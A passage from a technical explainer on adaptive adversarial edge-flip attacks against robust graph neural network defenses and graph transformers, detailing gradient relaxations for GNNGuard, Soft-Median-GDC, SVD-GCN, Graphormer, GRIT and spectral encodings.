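The GCN layer then uses $\Omega^{(l)}$, after the usual normalization, in place of the adjacency matrix. For a node with three neighbours, the weights might develop like this:

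| | Similarity | After the cut-off | After rescaling | After the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.727 | 2.07 |
| Neighbour B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 1.31 |
| Neighbour C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The node itself | | | 0.333 | 1.40 |

The exponential turns any positive number up to 1 into a weight between 1 and 2.72, so similar neighbours have only a modest advantage. If C's similarity were 0.10 instead of 0.05, its final weight would be 1.09, more than half of A's, which would then be 1.95. The cut-off is therefore the attacker's main obstacle, and an edge that barely clears it is almost as useful as any other.

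Mixing edge weights across layers helps the attacker a little more. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an edge with a weight of 1.09 in the first layer keeps a weight of 0.54 in the second, even if its similarity in that layer is below the cut-off.

In the first layer, the hidden vectors are the features, so edge flips can't change the similarities, as with Jaccard-GCN. Edge flips can change them from the second layer on. In the toy graph from the beginning, paper 3 contains only "gradient" and paper 5 only "protein", and after one round of plain GCN averaging their cosine similarity is still 0. If the attacker adds the link 1–5, some of paper 1's "gradient" reaches paper 5, and the similarity between papers 3 and 5 rises to 0.30. GNNGuard would have cut a link between papers 3 and 5 in both layers, but that link could now pass in the second. A mask computed once on the clean graph would have excluded this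 link from the whole search.

The position of the cut-off in the code also matters. If the code multiplies $A'_{ij}$ by $C_{ij}$ first and then sets every product below 0.1 to zero, the result on a real graph is the same as in step 2. But the product for an absent link is 0 however similar its endpoints are, so the code replaces it with a constant and the gradient disappears. PGD would also have trouble later in the search, because a flip with a weight of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.6 gives a product of only 0.06 and is cut, although the complete edge would survive.

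Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore applied the test to $C_{ij}$ alone, as in step 2. An absent link with a similarity of 0.6 then has $\partial S_{ij}/\partial A'_{ij} = 0.6$. They note that this differs from the released code and is important for the attack. The attack also has to turn gradients back on for steps 1 to 4, because $A'$ enters the model only through them. GNNGuard excludes these steps from the gradient calculation during training.

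The remaining problem is division by tiny numbers in step 3. Take a node whose original links all fall below the cut-off, and suppose PGD has given two new links a weight of 0.001 each. With a similarity of 0.5, each contributes $S_{ij} = 0.0005$, so $s_i = 0.001$. The derivative of $\Gamma_{ij}$ with respect to $S_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{s_i - S_{ij}}{s_i^2} = \frac{0.0005}{0.000001} = 500.$$

A few nodes like this can dominate a gradient step. Mujkanovic and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack. Since $s_i$ is now below $\varepsilon$, the code divides by 1 and the derivative is 1. The change doesn't affect the defense's output on a real graph, because each surviving edge contributes at least 0.1, so $s_i$ is either 0 or at least 0.1.

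Step 4 causes a relaxation gap that neither change removes. In the formula, the exponential turns a flip weight of 0.01 into a weight slightly above 1, almost as much as a complete edge gets. PGD can therefore spread its budget over many tiny flips that look effective together on the relaxed graph, but the final graph can contain only a few of them. Comparing the attack loss before and after drawing the final graph is especially important against GNNGuard.

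### Soft-Median-GDC

Soft-Median-GDC gives every neighbour some weight, but much less to outliers. For node $i$, the Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues changes the weight of neighbour $j$ from $A'_{ij}$ to

$$w_{ij} \;\propto\; A'_{ij}\; \text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)_{\!j}, \qquad c_j = \big\|\text{median}_i - H_j\big\|,$$

where $\text{median}_i$ is the weighted median of the neighbours' hidden vectors, taken separately for each entry, and $d$ is the number of entries. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance, and the 2022 study used 0.5. The softmax makes each weight proportional to $e^{-c_j/(T\sqrt d)}$. A final rescaling makes the $w_{ij}$ sum to the same total as the original weights.

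For example, suppose each hidden vector is a single number, four genuine inputs have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker adds a fifth with equal weight. For both of the attacker's options below, the median is 1.1:

| Added value | Distance from the median | $e^{-c/T}$ | Mean | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.0004 | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.449 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

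The extreme value does far more damage to a mean than the moderate value does, but the moderate value shifts the Soft Median further. An attack computed on a GCN will tend to choose extreme neighbours, which the Soft Median almost ignores.

An adaptive search should find neighbours like the second, but the standard computation calculates distances only for existing neighbours. A node that isn't yet linked to $i$ has no entry in $c$ and no softmax weight, so its link has zero value and zero gradient, even if adding it would be the most damaging flip available.

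Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by including the distance to every node in the graph in $c$ during the search. An absent neighbour then has a positive softmax weight, and the effect of its hidden vector on the gradient is proportional to $e^{-c_j/(T\sqrt d)}$. In the example, this factor is about a thousand times larger for the value 1.5 than for 5.0, so the gradient also shows which candidates the Soft Median would give a large weight. The extra distances don't change the layer's output on a given graph, because the final rescaling in the formula above cancels the increase in the softmax's denominator.

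The "GDC" part of the defense contains another hard filter. Before the first layer, it replaces the normalized adjacency matrix with a personalized PageRank matrix. The entry for $i$ and $j$ measures how much time a random walk spends at $j$ if it starts at $i$ and jumps back to $i$ with a probability of 15% at each step. The defense keeps only the 64 largest entries in each row (2.6% of the row on Cora ML) and sets the others to zero.

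An attacker can influence this decision, because a direct link to $j$ makes the walk visit $j$ more often. A complete link may well lift $j$ into the top 64. But the gradient describes the effect of an extremely weak link, which leaves $j$ outside the top 64, so the candidate link looks useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore left this filter out during the search.

Both changes take more memory because every row of the matrix is now full. This is no problem on Cora ML, where the matrix has 6.2 million entries, but it's impractical on the arXiv graph. PR-BCD avoids part of the problem because it works with an explicit list of sampled pairs, so the attacker needs distances only for the pairs in the current block.

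Even with these relaxations, the search needed the starting perturbations mentioned earlier, from a GCN for evasion and from ProGNN for poisoning, possibly because these flips already have weight. Their effect on the median and PageRank scores is therefore visible from the first step.

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* reports a global PR-BCD attack on arXiv in which the Soft Median did better than a GCN. Its own defense, RUNG, did better still:

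| Model | Clean | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.9% | 63.1% | 48.9% | 41.8% |
| Soft Median | 71.2% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| RUNG | 70.2% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

RUNG loses only four points when the attack budget rises from 1% to 10%, while the GCN loses 21. RUNG may be robust, but an attack that lacks useful gradients for most of its candidate edges also produces a curve this flat. A search without gradients, such as EvA, would be a valuable check.

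### Choosing a relaxation

For any other filter, the attacker can apply a mask, remove the threshold, or use a sigmoid or a straight-through gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the first two methods. The other two are common elsewhere in machine learning for handling non-differentiable steps.

A mask is exact when the filter's decisions are fixed. When they depend on the graph, a mask computed at the start excludes edges that the filter would keep after later flips, such as edge 3–5 in the toy graph, and can admit edges that the filter later deletes. Recomputing the mask at every step helps, but the gradient still contains no information about how to move a pair across the filter's threshold.

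Removing the threshold gives the attacker gradients for edges that the filter would otherwise hide. Mujkanovic and colleagues list this among the strategies that worked well. The approach fails if the search fills its budget with edges that the real filter deletes. The attack then does very well on the relaxed loss but barely changes the defended model's accuracy. This is most likely when the filter removes many of the edges an attacker would want and when edge flips have little influence on the filter's decisions.

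The attacker can also replace the threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. For a cut-off of 0.1, the factor $\mathbb{1}[C_{ij} \ge 0.1]$ becomes $\sigma\big((C_{ij} - 0.1)/\tau\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and $\tau$ sets the width of the transition:

| Similarity | Real filter | Sigmoid, $\tau = 0.1$ | Slope | Sigmoid, $\tau = 0.01$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
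| 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 | 2.35 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 0.993 | 0.66 |

The wide sigmoid has a useful slope everywhere, but it lets an edge with a similarity of 0.05 keep 38% of its weight when the real filter would delete it. The narrow sigmoid is close to the real filter, but its slope is tiny for pairs far from the cut-off and very large for those near it. Starting with a wide sigmoid and narrowing it during the search is a reasonable compromise, though it adds another setting to tune.

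A straight-through gradient uses the real threshold to compute the model's output and the sigmoid's derivative to compute the gradient, so the loss is always computed under the real filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this idea in their 2018 attacks on image defenses. However, the gradient belongs to a different function, so it may lead the search to raise a similarity from 0.02 to 0.08, which changes nothing, or to move pairs back and forth across the cut-off.

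On graphs, there is an additional trap. In GNNGuard, $S_{ij}$ is the product of $A'_{ij}$, $C_{ij}$ and the threshold factor. For an absent edge below the cut-off, both $A'_{ij}$ and the threshold factor are 0. If the attacker uses a straight-through gradient for the threshold factor alone, every term of the product rule still contains one of these zeros, and the edge gets no gradient. The attacker has to apply it to the whole product:

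$$S = S^{\text{soft}} + \text{stop}\big(S^{\text{hard}} - S^{\text{soft}}\big), \qquad S^{\text{soft}}_{ij} = A'_{ij}\, C_{ij}\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{C_{ij} - 0.1}{\tau}\right),$$

where $S^{\text{hard}}$ is the result with the real threshold and "stop" tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. The output is exactly $S^{\text{hard}}$, while the derivative with respect to $A'_{ij}$ is $C_{ij}\,\sigma\big((C_{ij}-0.1)/\tau\big)$. At a similarity of 0.05 and $\tau = 0.1$, this is 0.019 instead of 0. It is still 0 for a pair with no similarity at all, whichever option the attacker uses, because GNNGuard also multiplies each edge by its similarity.

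### Testing on the intact defense

These changes apply only during the search. The final evaluation must use the complete defense. GNNGuard needs its original $\varepsilon$, and Soft-Median-GDC needs distances to neighbours only and the top-64 filter restored. Otherwise, the attack has broken only a weakened version of the defense.

The attacker can also use the intact defense before the final evaluation, to rank PGD's final draws. Ranking requires no gradients, so the relaxed defense isn't needed for this step. Ranking on the relaxed defense could also mislead the attacker, because the top graph's high loss may come from edges that the real filter deletes.

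If the relaxed loss is high but the intact model's accuracy hardly falls, the attacker should count how many of the added edges survive the real filter. If most don't, the relaxation is too loose, and a mask or a narrower sigmoid may help. If most do, the damage was probably lost when PGD turned fractional flips into complete edges, and changing the filter's relaxation again won't recover it.

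## Replacing the low-rank step of SVD-GCN

Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard assess each edge using its two endpoints, but SVD-GCN replaces the whole adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, so a single edge flip can change every entry the GCN receives. An attacker has no threshold to remove or fixed mask to apply, and the exact gradient of the low-rank step is too unstable to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced this step with a simple formula that estimates how much of each flip remains after the approximation.

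### The observation behind the defense

A symmetric matrix such as $A$ is a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\, v_k v_k^\top.$$

The eigenvectors $v_k$ are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and contain one entry per node. The absolute value of the eigenvalue, $\sigma_k = |\lambda_k|$, is the singular value and measures how strong the pattern is. The rank-$r$ approximation, written $\text{LRA}(A)$, keeps only the $r$ patterns with the largest singular values.

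In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues compared the singular values of a graph before and after Nettack attacked one target. The large values hardly changed, and most of the change was among the small ones. The researchers had expected this because Nettack changes the links of only a few nodes and so leaves a fainter pattern than the graph's regular structure.

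Their defense approximates both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix and then trains a GCN on the results. They tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50, and rank 10 worked best. (The 2022 study used rank 50.) The table gives the share of target papers that the model classified correctly:

| | Citeseer | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83% | 82% |
| GCN after Nettack | 2% | 1% |
| Rank-10 defense, clean graph | 80% | 76% |
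| Rank-10 defense after Nettack | 64% | 59% |

Entezari and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for choosing the rank. If an attacker makes $n$ flips that all involve one target, the changed links form a star, whose largest singular value is $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack made $d + 2$ flips against a target with $d$ neighbours, so the attack's largest singular value was $\sqrt{d+2}$. They argued that the approximation removes the attack if this value is smaller than $\sigma_r$. They conceded that targets with more than $\sigma_r^2 - 2$ neighbours might not be safe, but estimated that at rank 10, fewer than 0.4% of the nodes in any of their three graphs had at least $\sigma_{10}^2$ neighbours.

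A more serious gap is that the argument treats the attack as a separate matrix, but the defense decomposes the sum of the attack and the original graph. An edge flip that fits one of the graph's strong patterns can become part of that pattern instead of forming a separate, weak pattern.

A six-node graph shows this, with a hub linked to four leaves and one isolated node. The singular values are 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the rank-2 approximation reproduces the graph exactly. Suppose the attacker links the hub to the isolated node. A single flip has a singular value of 1, well below 2, so by that argument the approximation should remove it. But the hub now has five leaves, and the new graph's only nonzero singular values are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt5$, so the rank-2 approximation keeps the new link in full.

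### Why the gradient is unstable

An attacker who wants to find such links with gradients could try to differentiate through the decomposition. When $A$ changes by a tiny amount $dA$, each eigenvector changes by

$$dv_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{v_j^\top\, (dA)\, v_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\; v_j.$$

The denominator is the gap between two eigenvalues. If the gap is tiny, a very small change in the graph rotates the eigenvector by a large angle, and if the gap is zero, the formula is undefined.

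Software that works with singular values has the same problem. According to the PyTorch documentation, gradients through the singular vectors are finite only if no singular value occurs twice, and they depend on the reciprocal of the smallest difference $\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2$. This reciprocal is about 12.5 for singular values of 4.00 and 3.99, and about 1,250 for 4.00 and 3.9999.

Repeated singular values are common in graphs. The six-node graph has two singular values of 2 and four of 0. In a citation graph, three papers whose only link is to the same fourth paper produce at least two singular values of 0.

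Some of these reciprocals cancel in the approximation as a whole, because it makes no difference if two kept patterns mix with each other. What remains is the mixing between a kept pattern $i$ and a dropped pattern $j$, which the derivative multiplies by

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}.$$

If the last kept eigenvalue is 4.00 and the first dropped one is 3.99, this factor is 400. Rewriting the gradient in this form would therefore avoid most of the infinities, but the gradient would still be unstable at the cut-off. It would also be a poor guide to the effect of a complete flip, because the flip could make the dropped pattern stronger than the kept one and swap the two.

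### Scoring the nodes

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the decomposition. They wrote the perturbed matrix as $A + \delta A$, where $\delta A$ contains only the flips, and asked how much of $\delta A$ remains after the low-rank step.

Row $i$ of $A$ can be treated as a point with $n$ coordinates, one for each possible neighbour. Adding the link $i$–$j$ moves this point one unit along coordinate $j$, a movement written as the vector $e_j$. The low-rank approximation projects every row onto the subspace spanned by the $r$ strongest eigenvectors, using the matrix

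$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

If the subspace stays where it was, the movement $e_j$ becomes $P e_j$. Its $j$-th entry is the part that still points in the original direction:

$$(P e_j)_j = P_{jj} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_{k,j}^2.$$

Thus each node has a score between 0 and 1, which is the sum of its squared entries in the strongest eigenvectors. The same link also moves row $j$ along coordinate $i$, and $P_{ii}$ of that movement survives. Since the matrix is symmetric, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the average:

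$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad \text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W.$$

The attacker decomposes the clean graph once, and both $\text{LRA}(A)$ and $W$ are constants from then on. If $B$ is the matrix on the right, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\, \delta A_{ij}} = W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial B_{ij}}.$$

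This has the same form as the mask for Jaccard-GCN, except that the factor can be anything from 0 to 1 and is only an estimate.

The nodes' scores add up to $r$, so at rank 50 on Cora ML the average score is $50/2{,}485$, or about 0.02. The low-rank step should therefore almost erase most edge flips between ordinary papers. But the scores are very uneven. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the strongest eigenvectors usually have only a few large entries, so a small group of nodes accounts for much of the total, and links to these nodes are the ones an attacker can use.

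The approximation assumes that the subspace barely moves when the attacker changes the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this held in practice. Their intuition is that a change along the dominant eigenvectors should make those eigenvectors even more dominant.

The derivation contains a small mistake that could matter in code. It describes $A$ as positive semi-definite, meaning that no eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are all zero in $A$ because the low-rank step comes before the GCN adds self-links. Any graph with at least one link therefore has both positive and negative eigenvalues. In the six-node graph, these are $2$ and $-2$.

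The method still works, since the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues and the sign of $\lambda_k$ doesn't appear in $P$, but the attacker has to sort the eigenvalues by absolute value. Sorting them from highest to lowest would pick 2 and 0 in the example and miss half of the hub's score.

### How accurate the scores are

At rank 2, the six-node graph keeps two eigenvectors. Each has an entry of $1/\sqrt2$ for the hub and entries of $1/(2\sqrt2)$ for the leaves, which are all positive in one eigenvector and all negative in the other. The isolated node has an entry of 0 in both. Squaring and adding gives

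$$P_{\text{hub}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1, \qquad P_{\text{leaf}} = \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac14, \qquad P_{\text{isolated}} = 0.$$

The attacker can add three kinds of link. For each, the table compares $W$ with the value that the new link has after an exact decomposition of the changed graph:

| New link | Predicted, $W$ | Exact | Singular values after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to isolated node | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.24, 2.24, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
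| Leaf to leaf | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.34, 1.81, 1, 0.47, 0, 0 |
| Leaf to isolated node | 0.125 | 0.36 | 2.07, 2.07, 0.84, 0.84, 0, 0 |

The order is right, but every prediction is too low, and the last one is too low by almost a factor of three.

Part of the error comes from taking the average. In a symmetric matrix, a change can survive through its row or through its column, so the two contributions should add up, apart from their overlap. When the dropped singular values are all zero, as they are here, the exact slope is

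$$P_{ii} + P_{jj} - P_{ii}P_{jj} - P_{ij}^2.$$

This expression gives 1, 0.375 and 0.25 for the three links, and is roughly twice $W$ when both scores are small. An attacker could try it instead of $W$, but it would also be an approximation on a real graph, where the dropped singular values are not all zero.

The rest of the error arises because the subspace does move. After the attacker links the hub to the isolated node, the isolated node's score rises from 0 to 0.2. Mujkanovic and colleagues expected this reinforcement, but it also means $W$ is out of date after the first flip. The effect is large here because the original graph has only four links. It should be much smaller for one flip on Cora ML, which has 5,069 links, though it could accumulate over 760 flips. Decomposing the graph again partway through the search would be a sensible precaution.

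$W$ also leaves out the side effects of a flip. When the attacker links two leaves, the exact low-rank approximation also gives each of them a link to itself of weight 0.40 and links of weight 0.11 to the other two leaves. The replacement changes only the two matrix entries for the new link.

These errors do less harm than their size suggests because the search depends mainly on how the flips rank. FGA picks the flips with the largest estimated gains, so doubling every $W$ would not change its choice. In PGD, the doubling would act much like a larger step size. The final evaluation runs the real decomposition on the attacked graph, so an error in $W$ can weaken the attack but can't make the defense look more fragile than it is.

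The relative sizes matter when two flips are close, because the search ranks flips by $W$ times the GCN's own gradient. Suppose the GCN's gradient is 1.5 times as large for the link from a leaf to the isolated node as for the link between two leaves. The search compares $0.125 \times 1.5 \approx 0.19$ with 0.25 and picks the link between the leaves. With the exact values, it would compare 0.54 with 0.40 and pick the link to the isolated node. This error is tolerable on a real graph, since $W$ is mainly needed to separate flips that mostly survive from flips that almost vanish. An evaluator can check whether it separates them by decomposing the graph exactly for each of a few hundred random flips and comparing the exact and approximate rankings.

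### Using the scores in other attacks

Nettack gives each candidate flip a score $s_{ij}$ that can be positive or negative. Multiplying this score by $W_{ij}$ would go wrong for negative scores. For example, two candidates might both have a score of $-1$, with weights of 0.5 and 0.01. The products are $-0.5$ and $-0.01$, so Nettack would prefer the flip that the defense removes almost completely. Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the weight to the exponential of the score instead, which is always positive, and then took the logarithm:

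$$s'_{ij} = \log\left(e^{s_{ij}}\, W_{ij}\right) = s_{ij} + \log W_{ij}.$$

The new scores are $-1.69$ and $-5.61$, and Nettack prefers the flip that survives.

A brute-force search doesn't use the replacement's gradients, but every trial requires a new decomposition. To save time, Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped all candidates with a weight below 0.2 and tried the rest in descending order of weight, so that the search could stop early.

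This removes most of the computation. A pair with a weight of at least 0.2 must include a node with a score of at least 0.2. The scores add up to 50, so Cora ML has at most 250 such nodes. If the target's score is close to zero, a direct link must go to a node with a score of at least about 0.4, of which there are at most about 125.

Brute force's guarantee for a budget of one flip no longer holds with the shortcut, because the search never tries the discarded candidates, some of which may survive much better than $W$ predicts. In the six-node graph, the search would discard the link from a leaf to the isolated node, although 36% of that link survives.

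The weights made the attacks on SVD-GCN stronger in both the global and the local tests of the 2022 study.

### The attack by the defense's own authors

Entezari and colleagues had already asked what would happen if an attack changed the large singular values. They designed one, called LowBlow, which starts from the changes that Nettack makes:

1. Decompose Nettack's change matrix $\delta A$ into its singular values and vectors.
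2. Replace some of the strongest of these with the corresponding singular values and vectors of the clean graph $A$.
3. Rebuild $\delta A$ from the result and add it to $A$.

They did the same with the feature matrix. The rank-10 defense then classified 31% of the targets correctly on Citeseer and 35% on Cora ML, compared with 64% and 59% after Nettack. This was good evidence that the defense was vulnerable to changes in the part of the spectrum it keeps.

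But the matrix that LowBlow produces is not a graph with a few flipped links, because a strong pattern of $A$ has nonzero, fractional entries for many pairs of nodes. In the six-node graph, adding the pattern with eigenvalue 2 would raise the weight of every existing link from 1 to 1.5, create a link of weight 0.25 between every pair of leaves, and give the hub a link of weight 1 to itself. None of these changes is an edge flip. On Cora ML, such a matrix can differ from the original in millions of entries, while a 15% budget allows changes to 1,520.

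LowBlow therefore can't show how robust the defense is within a budget of flips, whereas the attack with $W$ can because it ends with an ordinary graph made by complete flips.

Entezari and colleagues rejected LowBlow for a different reason. The attacked graph's degree distribution failed their test of similarity to the original, so they concluded that an owner would notice the attack. When they allowed only edge changes that preserved the distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values, and the defense worked. From this they inferred that unnoticeable attacks in general do not affect the large singular values.

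The evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak. By their own description, the test is so strict that it rejects 95% of pairs of samples that come from the *same* distribution, so little can be concluded about an attack that fails it. The degree distribution is also a questionable limit on an attacker, for the reasons it was dropped in the 2022 study.

### What the spectrum reveals about an attack

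The last column of the table for the six-node graph shows that attacks can have very different effects on the singular values. Linking a leaf to the isolated node raises the two largest values only from 2 to 2.07, but raises two of the zeros to 0.84. This resembles what Entezari and colleagues saw after Nettack. Linking the hub to the isolated node raises the two largest values to 2.24 and leaves all the others at zero. Both attacks add one link, so they count equally against the budget.

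The choice of nodes therefore determines where an attack appears in the spectrum, and it depends on the model under attack. A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links, so an attacker has a reason to use poorly connected nodes. These tend to have low scores in $P$, and links between them mostly affect the small singular values. This probably explains much of the original observation, though Nettack's choices also depend on the features and the target.

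An attacker facing SVD-GCN has the opposite incentive, because the low-rank approximation mostly removes links between poorly connected nodes but preserves links to nodes with high scores. It presumably also weakens many of an ordinary paper's genuine links, so a new link that survives carries more relative weight.

This would explain why the 2022 suite's graphs for SVD-GCN defeat that defense but hardly affect a GCN. In an evasion attack, the weights are fixed and SVD-GCN's inner GCN receives only the approximated matrix, so any flips that change its predictions must change the patterns that the defense keeps. The flips are legal and within the normal budget, and the attack does not need a dense matrix like LowBlow's.

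The observation about small singular values holds for Nettack's perturbations but not for structure attacks in general. Other defenses still rely on it. ProGNN's low-rank penalty comes from the same idea, and *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) assumes that Nettack and Metattack disturb the weak singular components and leave the strong ones intact. Neither attack was designed to target the strong components. For a new low-rank defense, flips with a high $W$ are a better first test than either attack, and finding them takes a single decomposition of the clean graph.

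## Designing a new relaxation: distances, random walks and spectra in graph transformers

An attacker may find no ready-made replacement for a component that blocks gradients in a model outside the 2022 study. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025), Foth, Gosch and colleagues designed replacements for such components in five models and used them in the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers.

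A graph transformer lets every node take information from every other node, linked or not. In each layer, node $i$ gives node $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}},$$

where the score $w_{ij}$ depends on the hidden vectors of the two nodes. This calculation is called attention, and in its basic form it ignores the links. Most graph transformers therefore add position encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph. The five that Foth and colleagues attacked are popular general-purpose models, not defenses. But many of the encodings make sense only for complete links, so they block an attacker's gradients just as a hard filter does.

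### Three principles

Foth and colleagues set three requirements for a relaxed model:

1. It gives the same output as the original on every graph whose links are all 0 or 1.
2. Its output changes continuously as link weights move between 0 and 1, and it has a gradient almost everywhere.
3. It needs little more memory and time than the original.

The first principle applies to attacked graphs as well as the clean one. If a relaxation matches the original model only on the clean graph, its error can grow with every flip, and the search may end on a graph that fools only the relaxed model. The principle doesn't remove the relaxation gap, because the two models can still differ at fractional weights.

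Rounding each fractional degree to the nearest whole number would satisfy the first principle but fail the second. The loss would stay flat while a link's weight rose from 0 to 0.5 and then jump. A few kinks are harmless, since neural networks train well with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a kink at zero.

Some of the replacements in the 2022 study don't meet these principles. Leaving out Soft-Median-GDC's top-64 filter breaks the first one, and the weights $W$ for SVD-GCN reproduce the low-rank step exactly only on the clean graph. Both attacks still worked, so it is better to treat the principles as design goals than as requirements for success.

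### Degrees and shortest paths

Graphormer, one of the five models, uses two lookup tables. The first has a learned vector $z_d$ for every possible number of neighbours $d$, and Graphormer adds this vector to the features of each node with $d$ neighbours. The second has a learned number $b_s$ for every shortest-path distance $s$, and Graphormer adds this number to the attention score of any two nodes at that distance.

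A lookup table has no entry for 2.3 neighbours, so no gradient passes through it. Foth and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest entries:

$$\tilde z = \eta\, z_{d+1} + (1 - \eta)\, z_{d},$$

where $d$ is the degree rounded down and $\eta$ is the remainder. With 2.3 neighbours, a node gets 70% of $z_2$ and 30% of $z_3$.

Distances need an extra step because a fractional link has no obvious length. Using the link's weight as its length would turn a link of weight 0.01 into an extremely short path, although the final graph will probably not contain that link. Foth and colleagues use the reciprocal instead:

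$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{A'_{ij}}.$$

A complete link then has length 1 and an absent link has infinite length, so the distances are correct on every discrete graph. The relaxed model finds the shortest path under these lengths and interpolates between $b_s$ and $b_{s+1}$.

For example, take five nodes in a line, 1–2–3–4–5, and suppose Graphormer has learned the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for distances of 1 to 4. The attacker gradually adds the link 1–5:

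| Weight of link 1–5 | Its length | Distance from 1 to 5 | Added to the score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.13 | 2.22 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The distance changes continuously, but the new link has no effect until its weight passes 1/4, when the link becomes shorter than the old route. For two nodes two steps apart, the threshold is 1/2. A search that starts from zero weights therefore gets no gradient for this link from the distances. By contrast, reducing an existing link's weight from 1 to 0.9 immediately lengthens every shortest path that depends on it.

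The degree encoding helps with additions. Once link 1–5 has even a small weight, node 1 has slightly more than one neighbour, and its vector starts to move from $z_1$ towards $z_2$. The two relaxations therefore give the search different information.

Several shortest paths can also connect the same two nodes, in which case the distance has no unique gradient. *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, picks one of these paths and differentiates the sum of its edge lengths.

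### Random walks

GRIT, another of the five models, describes each pair of nodes by random walks. If $M = D^{-1}A$, the entry for $i$ and $j$ in $M^s$ is the probability that a walk from $i$ is at $j$ after $s$ steps. GRIT uses the list

$$P_{ij} = \big[I,\; M,\; M^2,\; \dots,\; M^{k-1}\big]_{ij}$$

as the encoding of the pair, and adds the entries for $i = j$ to the node's own features.

This encoding needs no replacement, because its formula also works with fractional degrees. A walk follows a link of weight 0.3 with a correspondingly lower probability. In the line of five nodes, if the new link has weight $p$, a walk at node 1 steps to node 5 with probability $p/(1+p)$. This probability rises from 0 to 0.5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at $p = 0$ is 1, so the link has a useful gradient even before it has any weight.

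Soft-Median-GDC's PageRank matrix also comes from random walks, but the gradient was lost when the defense kept only the matrix's largest entries. An attacker should therefore check each step of a component separately before replacing the whole component.

### Spectral encodings

SAN and GPS take their position encodings from the graph Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$. They compute its smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and the corresponding eigenvectors $u_i$ (between 10 and 24 in these experiments), and a small network turns each node's entries into an encoding.

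The eigenvectors cause the same instability as in SVD-GCN when two eigenvalues are close. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, as is the choice of eigenvectors for a repeated eigenvalue. The weights $W$ can't help because they estimate how much of a flip remains in the rebuilt matrix, whereas SAN and GPS use the eigenvectors themselves.

Foth and colleagues decompose the clean graph once and estimate how a change $\delta L$ in the Laplacian shifts the result:

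$$\tilde\lambda_i = \lambda_i + u_i^\top\, \delta L\, u_i, \qquad \tilde u_i = u_i + \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j \ne \lambda_i} \frac{u_j^\top\, \delta L\, u_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\; u_j.$$

The second formula has the same denominators that made SVD-GCN's exact gradient unstable, but here they come from the clean graph and stay fixed, so they can't become tiny during the search. But two eigenvalues that were already close on the clean graph still produce a large coefficient.

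These formulas are exact for the clean graph and only approximate for any other, so they don't fully satisfy the first principle. The error is visible on three nodes in a line when the attacker closes the triangle:

| Eigenvalue before the flip | Estimate after the flip | Exact value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.457 | 1.5 |

The smallest eigenvalue of a graph Laplacian is always 0, so no graph can have the estimated smallest eigenvalue of 0.043. The error is small here, even though the flip increases the number of links by half.

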